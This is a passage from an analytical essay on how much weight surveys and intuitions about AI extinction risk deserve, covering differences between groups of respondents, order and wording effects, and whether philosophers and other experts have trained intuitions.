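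Dietterich's broader criticism is harder to answer. He doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and AI Impacts does not require them to justify their numbers. Many of the answers are therefore probably intuitions in the sense used here. Grace says much the same in the FAQ, where AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. She defends collecting them because people had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey showed that many do. For that purpose, the difference between 3% and 10% hardly matters, but it would matter if the same researchers would have written 1 in 30 million in another format, since few people would call that a worry.

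O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking experts for the probability of extinction reveals little about their uncertainty and leaves them no room to describe the risks in their own way. In the summer of 2024, they surveyed 4,260 AI researchers and instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", then sorted the written answers into topics. Only about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. A further 4% were most worried about aligning AI with human values or keeping it under control.

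O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% as a corrective to the attention extinction receives. It is good evidence about researchers' priorities, but it doesn't conflict with a median probability of 5%. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and misinformation is almost certain can name misinformation as the greater worry. The respondents to Grace's survey seem to have felt that way. When AI Impacts asked half of them how much concern 11 scenarios deserved, the spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

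The two surveys therefore measure different things, and each could mislead people. An open question records what comes to mind first, so a danger that people consider serious but remote will rarely appear. A direct question makes everyone give a probability of extinction, including those who had never considered it. A single median hides disagreement, as O'Donovan and colleagues point out, but respondents' individual probabilities can reveal it. In the 2023 survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one, which asking about their greatest worry would not have shown.

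### What people were asked just before

There is much less evidence about the effect of question order than about the effect of wording. Answering questions about particular occupations first may have led respondents to forecast later dates for full automation, but Grace and colleagues could not isolate this effect because those questions came with a different definition and different instructions. Hou and colleagues showed everyone their statements about loss of control in the same order, and recommend that future experimenters shuffle them.

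The 2023 survey could provide a better test. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they reached any mention of extinction. AI Impacts mentions this to show that the survey did not dwell on extinction, but does not compare the two halves' later answers. Because the assignment was random, comparing them would show whether thinking about everyday risks first changes the probability that people give to extinction.

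The direction of the effect is hard to predict. Everyday risks might make extinction look like science fiction by contrast, or they might put people in a worried frame of mind. The trolley dilemmas offer little guidance, since order clearly affected only one of them. Soares asks his audiences to imagine the razor crabs before he shows them what AI can do, and nobody knows how differently they would respond if he reversed the order.

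## How judgments of AI danger differ between groups

AI researchers gave very different answers to the same question about extinction. Their answers vary partly with where they studied and how much they have thought about the subject, and estimates differ even more between communities. Restrictionists can count such a difference against an intuition only if the factor behind it is irrelevant, since people who know different things can reasonably give different estimates.

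### Region, employer and gender

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median probability of 10% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5% for those who studied in North America and 5% for those who studied in Europe. Grace and colleagues found that those who studied in Asia also expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the other researchers did.

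AI Impacts compared people by where they studied, not where they were born, so someone born in Beijing who took a first degree in Toronto counts as North American. Birthplace has no bearing on whether AI will kill anyone, so variation by birthplace would be the kind that restrictionists complain about. Place of study could be relevant, because universities in different regions may teach different things or send their graduates into different branches of AI. The regional differences in extinction estimates and forecast dates may also be connected, since people who expect powerful machines sooner may think there is less time to make them safe. This would explain the higher estimates of extinction, but not why the forecast dates differ by region.

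If the regional groups had the same evidence, the square-root formula implies that at least one median is off by a factor of 1.4 or more, which is a modest error. The regional difference also disappears when the question changes. On the survey's general question about long-run outcomes, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every region. Researchers who studied in Asia were slightly more hopeful here than those who studied in North America, with a median of 15% rather than 10% for an extremely good outcome and 10% rather than 15% for a moderately bad one. It would therefore be misleading to say simply that researchers who studied in Asia fear AI more.

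Interviews with AI researchers suggest, if anything, the opposite pattern. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that participants who knew the Chinese research community described widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. A professor from China said of the country's AI companies, "They just want to use AI to make some money." Several participants with a European perspective also contrasted the scepticism around them with the mood in Silicon Valley. The paper calls these regional comparisons speculative because it has little data, and some participants were describing other people's opinions. The interviews don't strictly contradict the survey, since China is only part of Asia and someone can doubt an intelligence explosion but still fear a slower loss of control.

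Researchers in industry and at universities gave the same median probability, 5%, for both extinction and an extremely bad outcome. This is evidence that people do not play down the danger when their salaries depend on the technology, or at least not by much. But the proportion of industry researchers in a sample of respondents was only 61% of that in a sample of non-respondents, and those who did not respond may think differently.

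In the AI Impacts survey, women generally expected less extreme outcomes than men, whether good or bad. Women were also less likely to respond, but they made up only about one in ten of the researchers contacted, which limits how much this could have distorted the overall results. A respondent's gender, like their birthplace, has no bearing on how dangerous AI is, but the gender difference needs confirming before anyone bases an argument on it. Grace and colleagues checked several demographic factors and found that most had no significant association with people's answers. With that many checks, one factor may appear to matter by chance, and most of the gender differences that philosophers once suspected in their own field have not held up.

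### People who have thought more about the danger

Thinking about a subject is relevant to judging it well. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal" gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who answered "a little" or "very little".

Grace and colleagues also report a much larger difference. Among people who had thought a lot about the issue, 71% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The 71% conflicts with another table in the paper, where the median answer to the same question among people who had thought more is 5%. With that median, no more than half of them can have answered above 10%. The medians of 9% and 5% for extinction are a safer guide.

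Survey respondents could choose "very little" if they couldn't remember thinking about the issue at all, and "a little" if it had come up in conversation a few times. AI Impacts points out that these respondents gave the same median as the whole sample, 5%, so people with a special interest in AI risk cannot have produced that figure. This is a good answer to critics who suspect that worried people were overrepresented in the survey, but it also means that hundreds of researchers estimated the chance of human extinction after almost no thought.

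AI researchers with long experience were slightly less worried. Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those with 20 or more years in their current field. Veterans may be more sceptical because they have watched earlier predictions fail, or they may know less about recent methods. Among researchers with more than 1,000 citations, the figure was 59%, close to the overall rate.

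Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured knowledge more directly. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, and the 111 who replied rated their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the claim that almost any goal gives an AI reason to seek power. The usual argument for danger relies on this claim, yet 63% of respondents had never heard the term or had only heard of it.

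In Field's survey, the participants least familiar with safety concepts were also the least worried. Field describes two clusters of opinion. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can switch off a system that misbehaves. People in the second see AI as an agent that may escape control and develop a drive to preserve itself. On a five-point scale of agreement, AI safety researchers gave an average of 1.3 to the claim that we can always turn AIs off if they behave badly, while academics gave 2.9.

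Field suggests that unfamiliarity with safety concepts influences how people assess the risk, and recommends explaining the concepts more widely. But the comparison cannot show that unfamiliarity makes people complacent, because safety researchers know the concepts from their work, and many may have chosen that work because they were already worried. The survey also included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme Field belonged to.

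The test of familiarity was also one-sided, because Field did not ask about the sceptics' arguments. People who know what instrumental convergence means have come across an argument for danger but may not have seen the best replies to it. The most worried participants were slightly less familiar with the machine learning terms, so a sceptic could equally claim that worry comes from knowing too little about how AI systems work. Neither conclusion follows from the correlations alone.

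Using AI may affect people's concern about it differently than studying its risks does. Grace and colleagues cite a poll in which American voters who had tried AI were generally less concerned about it than those who had not. The AI researchers in their own survey, who had far more experience with the technology, were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it.

### Forecasters and people who work on AI risk

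Differences between communities can be much larger than those between regions or employers. Grace and colleagues break down the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's estimates of extinction by AI by 2100 according to type of participant. The 95% intervals show how uncertain each median is because only a limited number of people took part:

| Participants | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
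| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The AI experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', although the two intervals overlap slightly. Technical knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the experts on nuclear and biological risks gave an answer similar to the AI experts'. Perhaps people who study catastrophes know something about them that superforecasters overlook, or perhaps people who find catastrophes plausible are more likely to study them.

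In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out why such groups disagree. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism community. For eight weeks, the two groups read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for possible events before 2030 that would change their minds.

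At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation) by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Some of this small change had little to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public.

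The original gap is weak evidence about experts or forecasters in general, because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. Its persistence is more informative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. After the groups had shared so much of their evidence, their median estimates still differed by a factor of about 170. By the square-root formula, at least one median differs by a factor of about 13 or more from whatever estimate the shared evidence supports.

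Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the groups' starting assumptions. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants began from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. The concerned participants also trusted arguments with several theoretical steps, while the sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems behaving dangerously.

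Both starting points are relevant, but the facts about slow change and extinct mammals don't determine which is the better guide to AI, and people may choose between them by intuition. That choice could depend on temperament or on which community a person happened to join. Participants in both groups also said that learning whether their peers had changed their minds would tell them a lot. This is sensible if the peers have new evidence, but a community whose members all wait for one another could keep a mistaken estimate for a long time.

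Neither group held the dismissal intuition. Many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. For a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned participants 40%. They differed mainly over timing. The concerned participants' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

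People who work on preventing catastrophes give some of the highest estimates. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 people attending a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk was a 25% probability that humanity would become extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The question covered every cause, not only AI, so the figure is not directly comparable with the others. We would also expect a high figure from this group whether or not the danger is real, because people seldom spend their careers preventing something they consider almost impossible.

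### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

Self-selection can also be strong among people with no professional connection to AI. Before the Harvard talk in March 2026 where Soares described the razor crabs, 93% of the audience members studied agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement in a 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Different wording cannot explain these gaps. AI had advanced by 2026, which may explain some of the rise, but the audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

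Soares and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who led the discussion, compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event, which included a short talk, a longer conversation in which Kestin raised objections, and audience questions. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40% to 60% range to the 60% to 80% range, although 61% of people did not change their answer.

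The people who had heard least about the subject were the most likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs and 3% lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it, though two people are too few to show a trend.

We would expect this if the event gave newcomers information that others already had, but newcomers may also be easier to sway with a vivid story, whether or not it is sound. Soares and Kestin note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and interpret this as a sign that these people had updated their beliefs. A misleading talk could have the same effect. There was no comparison group, and some people may have given higher answers because they had just heard a speaker who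 wanted them to worry.

The answers from before the event are more useful for understanding the effect of knowledge. People who had heard a lot about the arguments then gave estimates similar to those of people who had heard little, whereas in Field's survey familiarity went with greater worry. This may be because everyone at the Harvard event was interested enough to attend, so comparing them removed some of the difference between people who seek out the subject and people who avoid it. If so, much of the association in other surveys may come from who chooses to read about AI risk. This is weak evidence, because the audience was small and people rated their earlier familiarity after the talk, which could have affected how much they thought they had known.

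### How to separate learning from selection

A difference between people who have studied AI risk and people who have not can arise in two ways. Those who study it may have been more worried to begin with (selection), or studying it may have changed their estimates (learning). If the estimates of people who never study it stay the same, then:

> gap now = gap before anyone studied the subject + change among those who studied it

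In the AI Impacts survey, the median was 9% among people who had thought more about the issue and 5% among those who had thought less. If the first group started at 5%, learning accounts for the whole four-point gap, and if they started at 9%, selection does. They could also have started at 12% and become less worried as they learned more, in which case learning reduced the gap. Researchers can't tell which of these happened from a survey that asks everyone only once.

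Researchers could ask people to estimate AI risk before they know much about it, for example when they begin a doctorate in computer science, and then follow them for several years. They would need to keep surveying those who lose interest. Otherwise, people who read the arguments and stop worrying would drop out of the study, and the remaining readers would make it look as if reading causes worry.

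Following people over time would still not prove that reading changed their minds, because other events in their lives could have led them both to read and to worry. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could randomly offer some people a course on AI risk and others a course on an unrelated subject, then compare everyone in the two groups, including those who never finished. Comparing only those who finished would reintroduce selection, since people who find the subject absurd are more likely to quit.

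Field randomly assigned 111 participants to read one of four short texts and then rate the nine statements again. Three of the texts warned about technological dangers, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Random assignment can separate the effect of reading from people's earlier opinions, but each text had only about 28 readers on average. An experiment needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of people who hold some view.

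None of Field's texts argued that people exaggerate the danger. A fuller experiment would give some participants the best case for danger, some the best case against it, and some both in random order. It would question them all again months later. If participants who read both cases gave similar estimates regardless of the order, restrictionists would have less reason to object to using these estimates as evidence.

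Experimenters cannot randomly assign people a birthplace, so they would need a different comparison to test the effect of region. They could compare AI researchers who grew up in the same country but studied in different ones, and those who studied together but grew up in different countries. People who study abroad differ from those who stay at home, so experimenters would also need to ask for estimates of AI danger before anyone left.

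## The reply that only expert intuitions count

Few of the people in the early experiments on how order, wording and culture affect intuitions had studied much philosophy. Many philosophers therefore saw no reason in the results to doubt their own intuitions. Philosophers who make this reply, known as the expertise defence, argue that only trained judges' intuitions count as evidence, and that studies of untrained people do not show that trained judges' intuitions are unstable. People in any field who trust experts' intuitions over the public's can make the same reply.

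### The comparison with mathematics and physics

Kirk Ludwig defended philosophers in 2007 by comparing them with mathematicians, as Rini recounts in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*. Untrained people have poor intuitions about the sizes of infinite collections. Most would guess that there are more whole numbers than even numbers, although mathematicians can pair them off one to one. Nobody concludes that mathematicians should distrust their own judgment. Rini explains in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* that defenders often make the same comparison with physics. A novice may expect a ball that leaves a curved tube to keep curving, but that is no evidence of what physicists expect.

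Ludwig thought an intuition matters only if it comes purely from competence with the relevant concepts. An answer on a questionnaire may instead reflect a misreading of the story or a guess about what the experimenter wants. He and Timothy Williamson, who defended philosophers on similar grounds in 2011, suggested that philosophical training sharpens the skills needed to judge a case well, such as noticing an ambiguity or recognising which details are relevant.

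The comparison is a good reason not to assume that philosophers share the public's errors, but it does not show that they avoid them. Physicists can test their predictions and mathematicians can check their proofs, while philosophers still disagree about many of their central questions. Horvath also distinguishes philosophers' general expertise, which nobody disputes, from the ability to judge imagined cases by intuition. A philosopher may know every theory of knowledge and still be no better than a student at judging whether Smith knows who will get the job.

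### Who has to supply the evidence

Williamson and other defenders placed the burden of proof on the critics, arguing that philosophers should not have to give up an important part of their practice because of experiments on non-philosophers. Weinberg, Gonnerman, Buckner and Alexander (2010) replied in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?* that this defence itself depends on an empirical claim, that training protects philosophers from the influences that sway other people. They considered several ways training might do this, including practical know-how in thinking about hypothetical cases, and found no good reason to believe that it does.

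They also drew on research into other kinds of expert. People usually become reliable judges by making many judgments and quickly learning which ones were wrong, but philosophers seldom get such feedback on their verdicts about cases. Horvath contrasts them with chess masters. A typical international master loses to an average club player in fewer than six games out of a thousand. Masters get this good by studying thousands of positions and learning from stronger players or computers which moves were best. Williamson argues that philosophy students get some practice of this kind, but Horvath thinks it falls far short of what mastery requires.

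Critics who say that philosophers' intuitions are unstable need evidence about philosophers, and so do philosophers who say that their own intuitions are stable. If neither side has such evidence, restrictionists have the stronger position, because they ask people to stop relying on an intuition only until someone shows that it is protected from this instability. According to Rini, both sides agreed that tests on professional philosophers would have to settle the matter.

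### Order and wording

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran the best-known tests. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they compared philosophers with academics from other fields and with people outside academia. Everyone judged several pairs of moral cases, and the experimenters varied which case in each pair came first. Some pairs were versions of the sidetrack and footbridge dilemmas. Others contrasted harming someone with failing to help, or compared people who behave equally badly but cause different amounts of harm, such as a drunk driver who kills someone and one who gets home without incident.

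All three groups showed order effects of similar size. For the trolley pairs, 73% of philosophers rated the two cases as morally equivalent if they had read the footbridge case first, compared with 54% if they had read the sidetrack case first (Schwitzgebel 2015).

The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted. Later in the questionnaire, they considered the doctrine of double effect, on which it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of doing so. Of those who had read the footbridge case first, 46% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of the rest. Non-philosophers' views of the doctrine did not shift this way. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspected that the philosophers had used their training to find a principle that fitted verdicts the order had already swayed.

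The two researchers then looked for a kind of philosopher, or a way of thinking, that would avoid the effect. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged the sidetrack dilemma and either the footbridge dilemma or a variant in which someone pulls a lever to drop the victim through a trapdoor instead of pushing him.

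| Participants and dilemmas | Rated equivalent, sidetrack first | Rated equivalent, sidetrack second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, sidetrack and footbridge | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, sidetrack and trapdoor | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The ethics specialists' answers shifted by 30 points and the other philosophers' by 10, though chance could explain that difference. Philosophers as a whole were not significantly more or less affected than the comparison group. Those familiar with the dilemmas and the doctrine (77%) were no less affected than other philosophers, nor were those who said they had held a stable opinion about them beforehand (40%) or those who claimed expertise on these very issues. Only about 100 philosophers claimed such expertise, so the experiment could have missed a modest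 advantage, but it would probably have detected a strong one.

The experimenters also tested a framing effect. In one story, a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read about the same programmes in terms of how many people would die. Across this story and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording described people saved, and 79% chose it when the wording described deaths. The figures for non-philosophers were 43% and 83%.

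If one programme is better, the philosophers' 47-point gap implies an average error rate of at least 23.5%. Perhaps neither is better, since both would save 200 people on average, but even then the wording still swayed many philosophers' decisions about hundreds of lives.

The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that such choices may be rational. Readers might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that people who read the words this way should do so every time. But when participants had already seen a similar story with the opposite wording, their choices moved closer to an even split.

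Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood objected, as Bach does, that people may learn something from the first case. Schwitzgebel replied that experts are unlikely to learn much from a case they already know. He added that order still affected philosophers' judgments of the doctrine of double effect in the 2012 study, even though they had all read both trolley cases by then. His point about experts is still plausible, but he and Cushman could not repeat this order effect in their second study, where 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine in one order and 62% in the other.

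### Other influences on philosophers' judgments

Temperament may also influence what philosophers find obvious. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, measured expertise by testing people's knowledge of the free will debate rather than by their degrees. Extraverts, and especially warm people, were more likely to judge that free will is possible in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Expertise did not remove this association. Rini notes that personality is less obviously a distorting influence than the order in which two stories are presented. Still, learning the arguments evidently did not bring people of different temperaments to the same view.

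Horvath describes two experiments from 2016 in which he and Alex Wiegmann compared specialists in the theory of knowledge with untrained people. They used three cases inspired by the philosophical literature, plus one clear case of knowledge and one of ignorance. The specialists did better on the clear case of ignorance, where about 4% of them agreed that a girl knew the outcome of a coin flip, compared with 34% of the untrained participants. On the other cases, the two groups' average answers fell on the same side of the scale.

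One of those answers contradicted the textbooks. In a well-known example, someone looks at a real barn without realising that the surrounding countryside is full of fake ones. Textbooks usually say that this person does not know it is a barn. In cases of this type, the specialists were divided but tended to say, like the untrained participants, that the person does know. A profession's accepted verdict can therefore differ from what many of its experts find intuitive.

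Other comparisons between philosophers and the public have given mixed results. In an experiment by Machery, 84% of philosophers of language and 77% of untrained people gave the causal-historical answer about the name "Gödel". However, *Expert or Esoteric?* reports that philosophers' intuitions about knowledge differ considerably from those of other academics, who largely agree with the public. In July, Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe were recruiting participants for a new study of philosophers' intuitions about thought experiments (Bauer, *Survey*, 2026).

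Small differences between philosophers and the public do not prove that philosophers judge badly, since both groups may be right. A defender could say that everyone understands knowledge or harm well enough, and that philosophers are better only at ignoring distractions. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested this by giving five stories to moral philosophers and untrained people. Each participant saw either versions expected to increase agreement with a moral claim or versions expected to reduce it.

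In one story, Carl can make a noise to lure a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", and others rated a version of the claim that ended with the fisherman being killed.

| Factor | Effect on moral philosophers | Effect on untrained people |
|---|---|---|
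| Describing uncertain outcomes as lives saved or lives lost | Yes | Yes |
| Mentioning the swimmers saved or the fisherman killed | Not detected | Yes |
| Mental accounting (grouping the same gains and losses differently) | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Adding a decoy (an inferior option that makes another look better) | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Describing the action from the actor's or an observer's viewpoint | Not detected | Not detected |

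Across all five stories, the manipulation affected both groups. The effect looked smaller among the philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the discussion beneath their article, Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that the philosophers' advantage on the shark story would also not be significant after a correction for testing several effects, though they expect it to hold up. They add that nobody could have predicted from the armchair which wording philosophers would resist.

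The result about viewpoint favors philosophers. Tobia and two co-authors reported in 2013 that philosophers judged an action differently depending on whether they imagined themselves or someone else doing it, with a gap of about 25 points. Horvath and Wiegmann's larger experiment found no such effect. Horvath also distrusts a report that the smell of disinfectant sways philosophers' moral judgments, because similar findings about smells have generally not held up.

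Other influences seem to affect philosophers at least as much as the public. Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer gave ethics experts two versions of the footbridge dilemma, one with the usual choice between pushing someone and doing nothing, and one that added four intermediate options. Experts judged the original two options differently depending on which version they had read first, while untrained people showed no significant change. In a study by Guido Löhr, 29% of philosophers answered inconsistently when asked about several versions of a machine that could give them a lifetime of happy but artificial experiences, though they were somewhat more consistent than untrained people.

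Horvath suspects that resistance to such influences comes only with exceptional skill. He cites a study in which the order of chess problems affected masters but not grandmasters. A single study of chess is weak evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that people far more skilled than the public can still be vulnerable.

### Whether these tests measure the right skill

Rini finds it strange that the order of familiar cases should affect philosophers. In the discussion of Schwitzgebel's post, she imagines asking the ethicist Peter Singer whether someone can consistently save a drowning child but give nothing to relieve poverty. Singer would not need a fresh intuition, because he has written about this question for more than forty years and would remember his answer. Philosophers who know the trolley dilemmas should likewise be able to remember their answers.

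Rini's explanation is that some of the philosophers had no settled answer to remember. In a separate survey, only 48% of philosophers accepted outright either turning the trolley or leaving it alone. The rest leaned one way or gave some other reply, such as that there is no fact of the matter. On Schwitzgebel and Cushman's questionnaire, people like these had to choose. If they produced the order effects and do not build theories on these verdicts, the results do not count against philosophers who hold firm views. Rini also cites an experiment by Jennifer Cole Wright in which untrained people's more confident judgments were less affected by the order of the cases.

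The 2015 study was partly an answer to this objection. In it, the philosophers who reported stable opinions were just as vulnerable as the others. Rini replies that professionals may not like to describe their opinions as unstable. She recommends that experimenters question the same philosophers on two occasions, let them answer "no settled view", and check whether the verdicts those philosophers confidently rely on have changed.

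That would be a better test, but Rini's reply also weakens the defence. If philosophers' own reports are a poor guide to which of their intuitions are stable, readers can't easily tell which ones to trust. Schwitzgebel expects that people who have published many articles on the trolley problem have stable views, but he points out that their work's success depends on a wider audience of philosophers, whose intuitions may be much less stable.

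Antti Kauppinen objected in 2007 that philosophers rely on reflective judgments rather than the spontaneous answers people give to questionnaires. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested a modest form of reflection. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley dilemma, compared with 49 seconds for the others, but the order and framing effects were no smaller.

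A brief pause is therefore not enough. But a philosopher writing an article may spend months on a case, compare it with others in different orders, and hear objections from colleagues. No experiment described here reproduces that process, so the results are stronger evidence against philosophers' first judgments than against the views they publish. The results also provide no evidence that the longer process works.

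In *Forming Impressions*, Elijah Chudnoff gives a different account of philosophers' expertise, describing much of philosophy as philosophers "talking each other into what they consider to be better intuitions". On this view, reasoning can change how a case strikes someone, much as a chess teacher can help a pupil see that a position is lost. Nobody has to be a recognised expert on knowledge or freedom to do this. De Cruz, in *Where Philosophical Intuitions Come From*, similarly regards philosophers as experts at eliciting intuitions when they argue with one another.

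The experiments on order and wording do little to undermine this proposal, because the participants judged the cases without anyone to argue with. But accepting it means giving up much of the original defence, since a philosopher's unaided reaction would have no special authority. The proposal also requires a way to tell better intuitions from merely different ones, because a skilled speaker can talk people into mistakes too.

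A study at the University of Warsaw illustrates the difficulty. Bartosz Maćkiewicz and two colleagues followed philosophy students for three and a half years and compared them with cognitive science students. According to Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?*, the philosophy students changed their verdicts on some cases but not on others in the same field. Around the time of their ethics course, for example, they changed their answers about whether a person may disconnect from a violinist who needs that person's body to survive, but not about the machine that provides happy experiences.

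The researchers found no persuasive evidence that learning about some cases affected students' judgments about cases their teachers had not discussed. They suspect the students mostly adopted the standard verdicts they had to learn. The study does not show what professionals can do, and the comparison students had also taken some philosophy. Also, if a teacher's argument improves a student's intuition, the student's new answer on a questionnaire may look the same as one copied from a textbook.

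### What a successful defence must show

Tobia and his co-authors argue that the defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better. They count resistance to irrelevant factors as part of being better, but it is clearer to treat it separately, since someone can give steady answers that are wrong. A successful defence in any field then has to show three things:

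1. **Experts judge differently from untrained people.** If both groups give the same answers to the same questions, any errors in the public's answers are the experts' errors too.
2. **Experts judge better.** Their answers may differ only because they learned the same textbook verdicts, or because people with unusual intuitions were more likely to enter the field.
3. **Experts resist the factor in question.** Evidence that wording does not sway them is no evidence that order does not.

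When experts' answers can be checked, their accuracy limits how much changes in a question's presentation can affect those answers. On a yes-or-no question, if experts are wrong an average of 5% of the time across two versions, switching versions can shift the share who say yes by at most 10 points. This is why people can reasonably trust a chess master even if order slightly affects the master's judgments. When there is no independent way to check the answers, the only option is to test directly whether experts resist such effects.

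The evidence also must be about the kind of judgment under dispute. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study of intelligence analysts, whose work involves judging uncertain threats. The analysts were more likely than college students to change their choices when the wording switched from lives saved to lives lost.

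## Whether AI experts have trained intuitions about danger

Experience improves some kinds of judgment far more than others. AI researchers' intuitions about danger should count for more than other people's only if the researchers have enough of the right kind of experience.

### When intuition becomes skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they found that they agreed most of the time. Klein had studied the commanders of firefighting crews, who made good decisions quickly without comparing options. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how well each would do, even after results from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless.

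Both accept the social scientist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition. A commander notices something about a fire, perhaps without being able to say what, and it brings to mind a pattern from earlier fires. The commanders Klein studied usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would go, and carried it out unless they spotted a problem. Chess masters work similarly, and can recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

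According to Kahneman and Klein, people develop this skill only under two conditions:

1. **Regularity.** There are reliable links between signs that a person could notice and what happens next.
2. **Opportunity to learn.** The person practises for a long time and gets quick, clear feedback.

A fireground commander meets both conditions. A burning building usually gives some sign that it is about to collapse, and the commander soon learns whether it does. Someone who forecasts politics decades ahead meets neither condition. Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such forecasting is impossible because history depends on accidents, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao being born male.

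This conclusion may be too strong, since a poor record could also mean that forecasters learned badly from a partly predictable world. Superforecasters do well on short-range questions, so politics has some regularities over months, if not over decades. But a forecaster who waits twenty years for each answer has little chance to learn from mistakes.

People can learn regularities that are only probable. A good poker player loses many hands but still learns which bets are favourable. Quick feedback can still be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

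One person can also be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, and auditors may judge accounts well but miss signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal. Experts cannot tell where their skill ends from how confident they feel, because wrong intuitions can feel as convincing as right ones.

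The psychologist James Shanteau had already looked for features of tasks that make expertise possible. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that other researchers had paid too little attention to the task and too much to the expert. He found skilled judgment among livestock judges, test pilots, astronomers and insurance analysts, but poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. These are the features he identified:

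| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | it keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge behaviour |
| they agree about what they are looking at | they disagree about it |
| outcomes are fairly predictable | outcomes are less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | each case is unique |
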